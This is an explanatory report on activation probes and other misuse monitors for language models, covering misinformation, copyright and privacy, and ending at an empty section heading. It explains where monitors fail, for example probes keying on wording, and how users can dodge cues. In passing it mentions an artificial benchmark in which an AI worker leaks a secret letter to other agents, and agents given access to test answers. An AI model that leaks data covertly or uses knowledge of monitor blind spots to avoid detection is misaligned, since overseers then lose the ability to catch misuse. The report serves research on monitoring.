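# Activation monitoring and harms that depend on external facts: misinformation, copyright and personal data

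## What does it mean for a harm to depend on facts outside the model?

An activation monitor checks a language model by examining the numbers the model computes as it works. It raises an alarm when these numbers resemble those from earlier examples of forbidden behaviour. Google runs such monitors on Gemini, its family of language models, to catch people looking for help with cyberattacks.

Besides cyberattacks, companies that offer language models usually forbid misinformation, copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal data. Each such class of forbidden content or use is called a policy category. These three are difficult for any monitor because whether someone has broken the rule often depends on an external fact, meaning a fact that settles the case but that nobody has stated in the conversation. For example, a date may have changed last week, or an advertising agency may lack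 a licence for a song.

### From activations to alarms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. For the word "deadline" in a question about voting, the activation at a middle layer might contain several thousand numbers, which reflect the word itself and what the model has computed from the words before it.

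A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, for instance "threat" or "no threat". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the steps. They take texts that carry a label, harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and store the activations from one layer near the middle. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and averages the result over all the tokens:

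f(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here S is the text, n its number of tokens, xⱼ the activation of token j, and w the list of weights. A standard function converts f(S) + b, where b is a learned constant, into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The operator picks a threshold above which a score sets off an alarm. With a threshold of 0.8, a conversation that scores 0.83 sets off the alarm and one that scores 0.6 passes.

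With averaging, one harmful line in a very long document hardly moves the mean. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs with probes that pick out the highest-scoring token or stretch of text. Both approaches need little extra compute, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a millionth of the compute needed for a second, medium-sized language model to read every conversation.

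Two rates describe how well a monitor performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of violations it flags. If 100 conversations contain threats and the monitor flags 43 of them, the rate is 43%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, so 10 alarms in 1,000 recipe requests is a rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A third measure, AUROC, covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless case, so at an AUROC of 0.9, a random threat outscores a random harmless message nine times in ten. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

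A monitor with a good AUROC can still make too many errors to be used alone. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, and the type they chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model they tried. If one conversation in a thousand breaks a rule, a monitor with the probe's rates would catch 43 of the 100 violations in 100,000 conversations and raise 999 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and sending doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute.

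In that experiment, McKenzie and colleagues counted a conversation as high-stakes when the text indicated that significant harm might follow. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label the conversations by reading the text, then checked a sample by hand and found good agreement. This works because the text contains the information needed to choose the label. To train a probe to detect unlicensed copying, somebody would have to look up the licence behind every training example. Otherwise, the probe would learn to reproduce what a reader would guess from the wording.

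### What settles a violation

In some cases the text is enough. A message that demands money and promises to burn down a shop is a threat, and a reader needs no archive to see it. (If the message turns out to be a line in a short story, the story is usually in the conversation too.)

In other cases the answer depends on a fact about the world that the model may have learned. For example, the claim that lead in drinking water is harmless is false, and the evidence against it appears many times in a large model's training data. The knowledge a model stores in its weights during training is called parametric knowledge.

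Some facts cannot be in the model because they are newer than its training data or are kept in private records, such as contracts or hospital files. Whether an output is harmful can also depend on who asks for it, for what purpose, what rights they have, and where the output goes.

Some policy categories fall under more than one of these headings, so a provider can't sort whole categories into those an activation monitor should handle and those it shouldn't.

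| What settles the case | Elections | Copyright | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself | A request for messages that will frighten a neighbourhood out of voting | A user who admits to having no licence and wants the lyrics for an advertisement anyway | A threat to publish a medical file unless the patient pays |
| A fact the model may have learned | The claim that Americans can vote by text message | Whether an eighteenth-century hymn is still in copyright | Whether an address is a company's published headquarters |
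| A fact it cannot have learned | A registration deadline that moved last week | A licence in an agency's files | A consent form the patient signed this morning |
| The context of use | A wrong polling date in an exercise for election staff, or on a leaflet | Lyrics for a singer's own practice, or for a television advertisement | A diagnosis on its way to a doctor, or to an employer |

So a monitor might do well on "elections" in a test made up of blatant voter intimidation and miss nearly every wrong date.

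A case can also move from one row to another. A deadline that changed after one model's training may be in the training data of the next. An operator can paste a contract into the conversation, which then contains the licence. Scientific support for a claim can also change while its wording stays the same. The US National Academies' report *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) gives the example of COVID-19. Scientists first agreed that the virus spread through surfaces, but within months the evidence led them to conclude that it spread through the air. A model whose training stopped in between would have learned the older consensus as the truth.

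### A deadline, a song and a diagnosis

Three cases recur in this report. In the first, someone asks a chatbot for the last day to register to vote. The chatbot gives the date that was correct when its developer collected the training data, but the state has since moved the deadline earlier. The answer is fluent and sounds helpful, but the user relies on it and registers too late to vote in the election.

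McQue (2026) reported on errors of this sort for the US broadcaster NPR just before the November 2026 midterm elections, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and found that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In September, Nix (2026) had reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* on a study that found problems in nearly a third of answers, though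 that figure also included incomplete answers. Some of these errors may come from chatbots misreading current web pages rather than from stale training data.

In the second case, two agencies each ask for the chorus of a well-known song to use in an advertisement. One has bought a licence and the other has not. If both type the same sentence, the model computes the same activations for both, so a probe cannot tell them apart. The case depends on two kinds of outside information together, a private record (the licence) and a context of use (the advertisement). The legal test for infringement raises further questions.

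In the third example, an assistant with access to patient files passes on a diagnosis. This is ordinary medical work if the diagnosis goes to the doctor treating the patient, but probably a serious breach if it goes to the patient's employer without the patient's agreement. The sentence containing the diagnosis can be identical in both cases. Cases like this motivate contextual integrity, the theory that privacy consists in information flowing by the norms of its setting. This example is a little easier for a monitor to judge than the song, since the conversation may well name the recipient, although it may give only an e-mail address.

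### Misinformation and disinformation

The chatbot with the old deadline was not trying to fool anyone, and intent is what distinguishes disinformation from other misinformation. The National Academies' committee counts a claim as misinformation about science when it is inconsistent with "the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The committee left intent out of this definition because it belongs to the person who shares the claim, it is hard to establish, and motive is "immaterial" to the effect on whoever receives the information. Disinformation is the sub-category of misinformation that people share knowing it is false.

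Definitions of misinformation vary a lot. The committee mentions a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. The European Commission uses "misinformation" only for false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, so nothing can be both misinformation and disinformation under its definitions. Intent is also hard to use in practice. *Defining disinformation across EU and VLOP policies* compares EU definitions with the rules of very large online platforms. It found that the dominant EU definitions require intentional spreading, but that the platforms are mostly unwilling to consider intent.

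In the wider sense of the term, misinformation is false content regardless of intent, and disinformation is the subset intended to deceive. This sense seems better for monitoring, because a wrong deadline does a voter the same harm whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

When a chatbot writes the text, the intent to deceive can come from the user while the words come from the model. For example, a user who knows that a deadline has passed might ask for a reminder leaflet with the wrong date on it. The user is creating disinformation, but if the model's training data had the old date, the leaflet agrees with what the model learned. A monitor that responds to signs of deception could catch this only if something in the request revealed the user's intent. If the user believed the old date was correct, there would be no deception to detect.

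### What the makers of moderation models concede

Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in July 2024, is a language model that labels prompts and responses safe or unsafe under fourteen categories. Meta warns in the documentation, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, that some categories "may require factual, up-to-date knowledge to be evaluated", and gives defamation, intellectual property and elections as examples. The reason is in Meta's definitions, which require defamation to be "verifiably false" and include factually incorrect information about the time, place or manner of voting in the elections category. Meta recommends "more complex systems" for uses that are highly sensitive to these hazards.

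Meta's examples don't include privacy, which is a bit odd. The privacy category covers "nonpublic" personal information, and whether a home address is public is a fact about the world, just as the date of an election is.

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, from April 2025, repeats the warning almost word for word, with the same three examples and advice. Meta reports that the newer model catches 69% of English-language violations in responses, with a false positive rate of 11%. Those figures are equally weighted averages over thirteen categories, so the model could do well on violent crime and badly on elections and still have much the same averages.

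Other developers include the outside facts in their definitions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of moderation models from the Chinese company Alibaba, defines a copyright violation as the use of protected work, including lyrics, "without the explicit permission of the copyright holder". Its personal-data category covers "unauthorized" disclosure of information such as medical records. It counts false information about public figures or government actions only if someone creates or spreads it deliberately, which limits the category to disinformation. A classifier would need information about permission or motive to apply any of these definitions strictly.

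Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context, but it probably doesn't solve the problem of harms that depend on external facts. The team trained one classifier to be strict and another to be lenient, then applied the label to examples on which the two disagreed. This method picks out borderline wording. A request for lyrics can be clearly worded even when the lyrics are unlicensed, and both classifiers would then give the same verdict without any information about the licence.

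The safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, takes a different approach. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes guidelines that tell human annotators to ignore whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice appears to be true. Instead, they check whether the response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer or, for elections, a link to an authoritative source. Any careful reader can check these things from the text alone, but the results are strange in the deadline case. A response that gives an outdated date with a disclaimer passes, while one that gives the correct date without a disclaimer or link fails. Llama Guard's elections category would reverse both verdicts.

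The same benchmark has a group of "contextual" hazards, but uses the word in a narrower sense. The group contains only sexual content and specialized advice, and an operator can switch off either category for a whole application, as a service for adults might do with sexual content. Privacy and intellectual property are in a different group, and the scheme does not distinguish the licensed agency from the unlicensed one.

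Meta's warning is about classifiers that read text, and it may apply a little less strictly to activation monitors. Llama Guard 3 is a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, and can draw only on its own training. A probe uses the activations of the monitored model, which may be far larger and have learned far more, so it could plausibly do better than a small filter when the harm depends on parametric knowledge. This doesn't help when the deadline moved after the large model's training ended, or when the licence is in an agency's files.

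## What do misuse detectors respond to: intent, topic or wording?

A probe uses only the part of what a model has learned that helps it fit its training examples, so what a monitor responds to depends heavily on how its developers chose those examples.

### From a policy to a detector

The first of four steps in building a detector for a policy category is to collect some examples that break the rule and some that don't. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this for biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Claude models used a written list of permitted and restricted content to generate about 70,000 prompts, half requesting information about building such weapons and half harmless. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues had security experts choose and label short cyberattack prompts.

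The developers then record activations, train the probe, and set a threshold using examples kept out of training. After comparing layers, McKenzie and colleagues recorded activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues score their detectors with a weighted average:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ·eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

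Here eᵢ is the error rate on one set of examples and wᵢ is the weight of that set. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally. Flagging harmless questions would be harder to accept in a monitor for elections, where most of them come from voters.

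A probe is trained on two sets of examples rather than on the text of the policy, and training will exploit any difference that helps to separate them. That difference might be the user's intent, but it might also be the topic or the punctuation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives an extreme example from two widely used datasets. Every prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, but almost none of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, do. A classifier that uses only the final punctuation separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

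McKenzie and colleagues had the same problem when they asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier based only on which words a message contains, and used it to remove messages whose stakes could be identified from words like "minor" or "trivial".

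### Where the method works

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes for biological weapons with separate language models trained as classifiers. One of their best probes keeps a running average of the token scores sₜ and reports the highest value that the average reaches:

EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁

The probe tested by Cunningham and colleagues can pick out a short dangerous passage even in a long prompt. Its performance fell between that of two separate classifiers that need about 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. Retraining only the last layer of the main model gave a detector about as good as a separate classifier that needs 25%. Using either detector as a first filter, and running their most compute-intensive classifier only on what it flagged, cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. They had not yet let attackers try to beat these detectors directly.

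Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for cyberattacks on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Their tests included attacks hidden in very long collections of code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The attention probe averages over tokens using learned weights. The rolling-window probe does this within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

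| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

They also built a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes those with intermediate scores to the language model. A cascade with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and many overlap.

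McKenzie and colleagues also got good results from a cascade. They found that their probe improved noticeably with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run, and with more it overtook the best language model they had prompted for the task. This helps developers who can get such labels, but it also means that the original probe had learned some things about its artificial training messages that didn't carry over.

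These subjects are easier for misuse detection because detailed instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, and an expert can recognize them from the text. The labels are therefore mostly right, and a probe that responds to the subject and the level of detail will also get most cases right.

### When a probe learns the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for harmful requests mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained each probe on a pair of public datasets, one harmful and one harmless. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same datasets, but often failed completely on other datasets. Probes trained on a set of forbidden questions, with Alpaca as the harmless set, recognized at most 7.5% of the harmful requests in another dataset, HarmBench, and one recognized none.

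Part of the explanation may be that the forbidden examples were questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would fail to flag a harmful instruction.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences and doesn't use a language model. It did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with accuracy above 95% in most cases. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences, depending on the model and dataset. Full stops can't be the whole explanation, because HarmBench prompts don't end in one and the probes did just as badly on those.

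When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless sentences, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. Single words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

The models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful, answering correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset. So the models could identify harmful requests, but the probes relied on an easier cue.

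In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace tested 39 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in its training. One copy, from the very start, still had random weights, which makes it a useful control. Even in that copy, activations separated harmful from harmless prompts with a high AUROC. A model with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so the separation must have come from the tokens themselves. When they had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROC in early copies dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories.

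However, it stayed close to the maximum for privacy violations and violence, even with random weights. Some other cue in those prompts must have survived the rewriting. A high score on this privacy dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize an improper disclosure.

The same control would help in interpreting *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper concludes that "safety-relevant information already lives in LLM hidden states", in a form that a simple classifier can use. That may be true, but the scores alone don't establish it, because a probe can also separate violations from harmless text by their wording.

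Adding harmless training examples on the same subject isn't enough to prevent false alarms, according to He, Sel and colleagues (2026) in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Anthropic had already trained probes with a lot of harmless material about biology, but the probes still flagged experts who used sensitive terms. He and colleagues blame the way these probes combine token scores, which lets a few high-scoring words decide the result. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the mean of the eight highest windows, so that one alarming term has less influence. During training, they also penalize isolated spikes in the scores of harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more violations than earlier ones.

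The improvement was much smaller on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, at about one percentage point or less on a measure similar to AUROC. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the definition of "high-stakes" is looser and the conversations are shorter. A misinformation monitor would have both problems, since definitions of misinformation vary and an answer about a voting deadline may be one sentence long.

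### Harmfulness and refusal

Models seem to represent harmfulness itself as well as the wording that often goes with it. Maruyama and Pace also used Wang and colleagues' pairs of datasets, in which one dataset keeps the sentence structure of the other but removes the harm. On these, the copy with random weights scored near chance and the AUROC rose during training, so the trained model had evidently learned something that distinguishes harmful sentences from harmless ones with the same structure.

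A probe for harmfulness might only be predicting whether the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

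Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these patterns affect what the model does. After each harmless request, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". They then steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it ran. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", although the same steering made the model refuse harmless requests when the question was left out. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model uses the harmfulness pattern when it judges a request.

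Llorente-Saguer's results suggest the same thing. After removing final punctuation from the prompts, he computed a direction in each of twelve small models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The mean AUROC was 0.98, and at a false positive rate of 1% the method caught 80% of harmful prompts. It worked almost as well in versions of the models whose refusal mechanism other developers had removed. It also worked on HarmBench, where most of Wang and colleagues' probes had failed. The choice of examples may explain much of this difference, since both of Llorente-Saguer's training sets consist of instructions.

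The two studies' results on harmless questions with alarming words are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Llorente-Saguer reports an AUROC of at least 0.975 for separating harmful prompts from the same set of questions that caused many false alarms for Wang and colleagues. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank against each other, so it can be high even if most of the harmless questions score above a threshold chosen with easier examples.

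There may not be a single "harmfulness direction". Llorente-Saguer found one direction by taking the maximum over all the tokens in a prompt and another by using only the last token. The two were about 73 degrees apart, but both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading the activations, which may not be the feature the model uses.

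More recent results are also fairly encouraging. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that a detector combining signals from several layers outperforms leading open moderation models and generalizes better to unfamiliar benchmarks. *HARC* (2026) finds separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. Carefully built probes seem able to detect requests that the model would itself judge harmful, but a model that learned the old deadline may have no basis for judging that a leaflet with that deadline is harmful.

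### GAVEL and its elections rule

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid irrelevant patterns by training a detector for 23 "cognitive elements", rather than for whole categories, and combining these elements with logical rules. They say that datasets for broad categories such as "misinformation" produce many false alarms. Some of the elements are things the model tells the user to do, like clicking a link or sending money. Others are tasks and behaviours, like creating content or making a threat, and the rest are topics, such as taxation.

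For each element, Rozenfeld and colleagues collect about 300 short texts, for instance threatening sentences. They ask the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and record activations as it writes. A small neural network learns from these recordings to recognize which elements are present. An operator can then write rules like these, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

phishing = create content ∧ (click or enter ∨ provide or give ∨ personal information)

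elections = create content ∧ electoral politics

To test the rules, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write dialogues for nine kinds of misuse and GPT-5 check them. Each kind has 150 misuse dialogues, including 50 set aside for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. The researchers compared GAVEL with a more conventional classifier that predicts the kind of misuse directly from activations. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had a mean AUROC of 0.99 and the conventional classifier 0.97. The difference was larger for elections, where GAVEL had an AUROC of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 2%, compared with 0.90 and 12% for the conventional classifier.

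The comparison is a bit unfair to the conventional classifier. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained it on 9,000 misuse dialogues and don't mention any harmless ones. GAVEL doesn't need harmless training examples either, which is an advantage, but developers who build a detector for one category normally use them. The training data for the Gemini probes, for example, included harmless security questions. GAVEL might have a smaller advantage over a probe like that. GAVEL also flagged 8.8% of the conversations in one general collection and 0.8% in another, which is a lot for a monitor that has to run on all traffic.

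Still, GAVEL's elements don't rely on particular English words. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained them on English text and also tested four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. The rules caught 86% to 98% of the misuse dialogues in those languages, with false positive rates of 2% or less.

The elections rule detects a topic and a task, as it was written to do. Rozenfeld and colleagues define "create content" as producing structured content such as posts, articles or reports, and "electoral politics" as the presence of elections, parties, candidates, campaigns or partisan views. Neither definition depends on whether anything is false or misleading. A correct guide to polling stations meets both conditions, so the rule should flag it. A chatbot that gives an outdated registration deadline in a single sentence has arguably not produced structured content, so the rule may well not flag it.

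The rule is met if both elements appear anywhere in the monitored stretch, even separately. In the experiments, that stretch was usually the whole conversation. In principle, a user who asks for a blog post about cakes and later asks who is running for mayor would set off the alarm.

The rule's false positive rate is only 2%, so the harmless dialogues can hardly have included much writing about elections, which the rule would have flagged unless the detector missed the elements. For racism, Rozenfeld and colleagues say that the harmless dialogues include questions about the culture or history of ethnic groups. If they built the elections set in the same way, the test mainly shows that GAVEL can tell writing about politics from asking about it. This could be useful to a company that wants no campaign material from its chatbot, but it isn't a test for misinformation.

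One of the other elements, "incorrect SQL syntax", does involve an error. It covers malformed or illogical database commands and, together with the task of writing such commands, forms the rule for a type of cyberattack. This works because the error is visible in the command itself, whereas an outdated deadline looks just like a correct one.

GAVEL is less useful for copyright and privacy. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention intellectual property infringement as a harm operators may need to detect, but none of the 23 elements concerns copying, licences or permission, and none of the nine tests covers infringement. Their "personal information" element is a topic, defined as the presence of sensitive personal data, so it would probably respond to a diagnosis whether the message goes to a doctor or to an employer. This does little harm in the phishing rule, which also requires the model to be creating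 content. If used as a privacy monitor, however, the element would constantly flag a hospital's ordinary work.

### Have these detectors earned the word "intent"?

The papers by Llorente-Saguer and by He and colleagues both have "intent" in their titles, and Rozenfeld and colleagues write that GAVEL "enables rules that encode intent directly". There is some evidence that misuse detectors respond to intent. The rolling-window probe for Gemini flagged about 91% of short attacks but under 7% of harmless security questions, and these figures would be much closer if it responded only to topic. Topic does have some effect, however, since the probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as harmless coding prompts.

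Kramár and colleagues give examples of harmless prompts and attack prompts. A harmless one asks how the 2017 breach at Equifax exploited a software flaw, and an attack prompt asks how to execute an SQL injection attack, which slips commands into a database. The prompts differ in the kind of help the user wants, which is plain from the text. The user's reasons don't affect the labels, which would stay the same if a student asked about the attack for a course or a criminal studied the old breach for ideas. A probe trained on such labels learns an intent-like feature, meaning an internal pattern that tracks an apparent aim.

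GAVEL sometimes detects an aim even more indirectly. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested it on a chatbot that slips self-promotion into medical advice. It caught 73% of these cases by detecting attempts to build trust in conversations about health care, while GPT-4, reading the text, caught 24%. Honest reassurance from a nurse would probably match the same description.

For threats and requests for weapons, an apparent aim is usually enough to identify misuse, and the better detectors seem to detect it. But probes that have only had to separate one public dataset from another haven't been shown to detect intent, because wording can explain most of their score. A convincing test would hold the topic and the task fixed and change only the aim. For elections, developers could use pairs of requests for the same leaflet, in which one user wants to help the neighbours vote and the other wants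 them to stay at home.

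## What can no detector learn from activations alone?

Better training examples can teach a probe to respond to a user's aim instead of the punctuation, but no probe can tell apart the two advertising agencies that type the same request, one with a licence and one without. A short argument from information theory shows why, and a calculation shows how much this reduces accuracy.

### Why activations add nothing to the conversation

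Let X be everything the model has read and written, including the operator's instructions, any documents in the conversation and the model's own replies. Let Z be the external fact, for example whether the agency has a licence. Whether there is a violation, Y, depends on both:

Y = g(X, Z)

Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and g stands for the policy. The activations, A, depend only on X, because a model with fixed weights computes the same numbers every time it processes the same tokens:

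A = f(X)

(Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but once a chatbot has chosen a word, that word is part of X. Computers also round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which has nothing to do with licences.)

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the violation that remains for someone who has X. The information that the activations add for that person is the further drop in uncertainty when they get A as well:

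I(Y; A | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A)

Anyone who has X can, in principle, run the model and compute A. Being handed A therefore leaves their uncertainty where it was, the two terms are equal, and

I(Y; A | X) = 0

This is the first half of Proposition 2 in Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on when a probe's score justifies an alarm. It means that a detector that already has everything the model had gains no further information about the violation from the model's activations. The second half is about decisions. If a rule h raises alarms based on the activations A, then h(A) is the same as h(f(X)), a rule that takes the conversation X, runs the model on it and applies h. Every activation monitor is therefore also a conversation monitor, so the best possible conversation monitor does at least as well as the best possible activation monitor.

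Gao adds that anyone who relies on this result must disclose any information the model had that the comparison leaves out. If an operator's hidden instructions mention the licence and a text classifier never receives them, a probe may seem to have found something beyond the text when it only had access to more text.

A similar result predates activation monitors. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proved that the activations of BERT, an early language model, hold no more information about a word's part of speech, for example, than the sentence itself does. They wrote that probing for such properties "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all". Both results follow from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about something else.

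### The lowest possible error

Even the best detector has to guess when X leaves Y open. To make as few errors as possible, it should flag a conversation when the chance of a violation is above one half and pass it otherwise. If the chance is 30%, it passes the conversation and is wrong 30% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it flags the conversation and is wrong 10% of the time. Either way, its error is the smaller of the two probabilities, and the lowest possible error overall is the average of these:

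lowest error = E[min(P(Y=1 | X), P(Y=0 | X))]

E is the average over all conversations. Subtracting this error from 1 gives the information ceiling, the best accuracy any detector can reach from the information it has.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real requests, but *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial tasks in which they can be calculated exactly. In one task, an AI worker leaks a secret letter to other agents half the time, by writing it at a set position in a 16-letter file name. An auditor who knows the secret letter can check for it, but the letter will sometimes be there by chance, so the lowest possible error is 1.9%. If the auditor knows only that the secret is in a range of about four letters, the lowest error rises to 7.4%, and with a range of about eight it is 14.5%. Each case description also includes details unrelated to the leak, such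 as the month and the region, which don't affect these figures.

Dai and colleagues also gave some AI agents access to the test answers. These agents could score 100% on the recorded answers, but when the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, average accuracy was below the ceiling. If a copyright monitor seems to do better than its ceiling, then probably either the answers leaked into the test or the test requests contain clues that real requests lack.

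### A thousand requests for lyrics

The same calculation works for lyrics, with made-up numbers. Suppose 1,000 agencies ask a chatbot for song lyrics to use in advertisements, and 300 of them have no licence. Among both the licensed and the unlicensed agencies, 60% state truthfully whether they have a licence. The other 40% don't mention it, and nothing else in their requests is related to whether they have one.

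| What the agency states | Unlicensed | Licensed | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it has no licence | 180 | 0 | 100% |
| Nothing about a licence | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| That it has a licence | 0 | 420 | 0% |

The best detector flags the first row and passes the last. It has to treat the 400 requests in the middle row alike, so it passes them all, which causes 120 errors; flagging them all would cause 280. The lowest possible error is therefore 120 in 1,000, or 12%, and the information ceiling is 88%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be wrong 30% of the time.

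To find the AUROC, let the detector give the first row a high score, the middle row a medium score and the last row a low one. Then draw one unlicensed and one licensed request at random. There is a 60% chance that the unlicensed agency has admitted it, and its request then outscores any licensed one. There is a 40% chance that it has not. In that case, its request outscores the licensed one if the licensed agency has mentioned its licence (60%) and ties with it otherwise (40%). A tie counts as half a win:

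AUROC = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92

With a threshold between the high and medium scores, the detector catches 180 of the 300 violations, a true positive rate of 60%, and raises no false alarms. To catch more, it has to flag some requests in the middle row, and because they all have the same score, it can only flag them at random. A false positive rate of 5% allows 35 false alarms among the 700 licensed agencies. Seven in ten requests in the middle row are licensed, so the detector can flag 50 requests from that row, which gives 35 false alarms and catches 15 more violations. This raises the true positive rate to (180 + 15) / 300 = 65%.

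The detector can only guess within the middle row, so its AUROC of 0.92, which would look respectable in a published table, comes entirely from agencies that revealed the answer. Those extra 50 alarms are right 30% of the time, the same rate as alarms on requests drawn at random from the full thousand.

The example also assumes that agencies tell the truth. Suppose agencies learn that admitting they have no licence sets off an alarm, and the 180 that used to admit it now claim to have one. There would then be 600 requests with a claimed licence, and 180 of those claims would be false. That is 30%, the same as the share of unlicensed agencies among those that don't mention a licence, so the claim no longer helps to tell the two groups apart. The lowest possible error goes back up to 30% and the AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe for lying wouldn't help unless the lie affected the wording, because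 the user is the one lying and the model has only the user's words.

### Clues in the conversation

In practice, the requests in the middle row would not all look alike. Suppose 90 of the 120 unlicensed requests, but only 70 of the 280 licensed ones, come from people who say they are making advertisements for a friend's shop. Most requests with this clue are then unlicensed, so the best detector flags them. It wrongly flags 70 licensed requests and misses 30 unlicensed ones among the remaining 240, making 100 errors instead of 120. The lowest possible error rate falls from 12% to 10%, and the AUROC rises to 0.96.

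This is a real improvement in the numbers, but the detector now wrongly flags 70 licensed people only because they resemble people without a licence. Anyone who learns what the clue is can also leave it out. A provider might use such a detector to choose which requests to check further, but it would be hard to justify refusing the lyrics on that basis.

Adding the missing fact to the conversation is the surer way to raise the limit on a detector's performance. Once the operator adds an accurate licence record, Z is part of X, so the chance of a violation is either 0 or 1 and the lowest possible error for that request is zero.

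### Why a probe can still beat a text classifier

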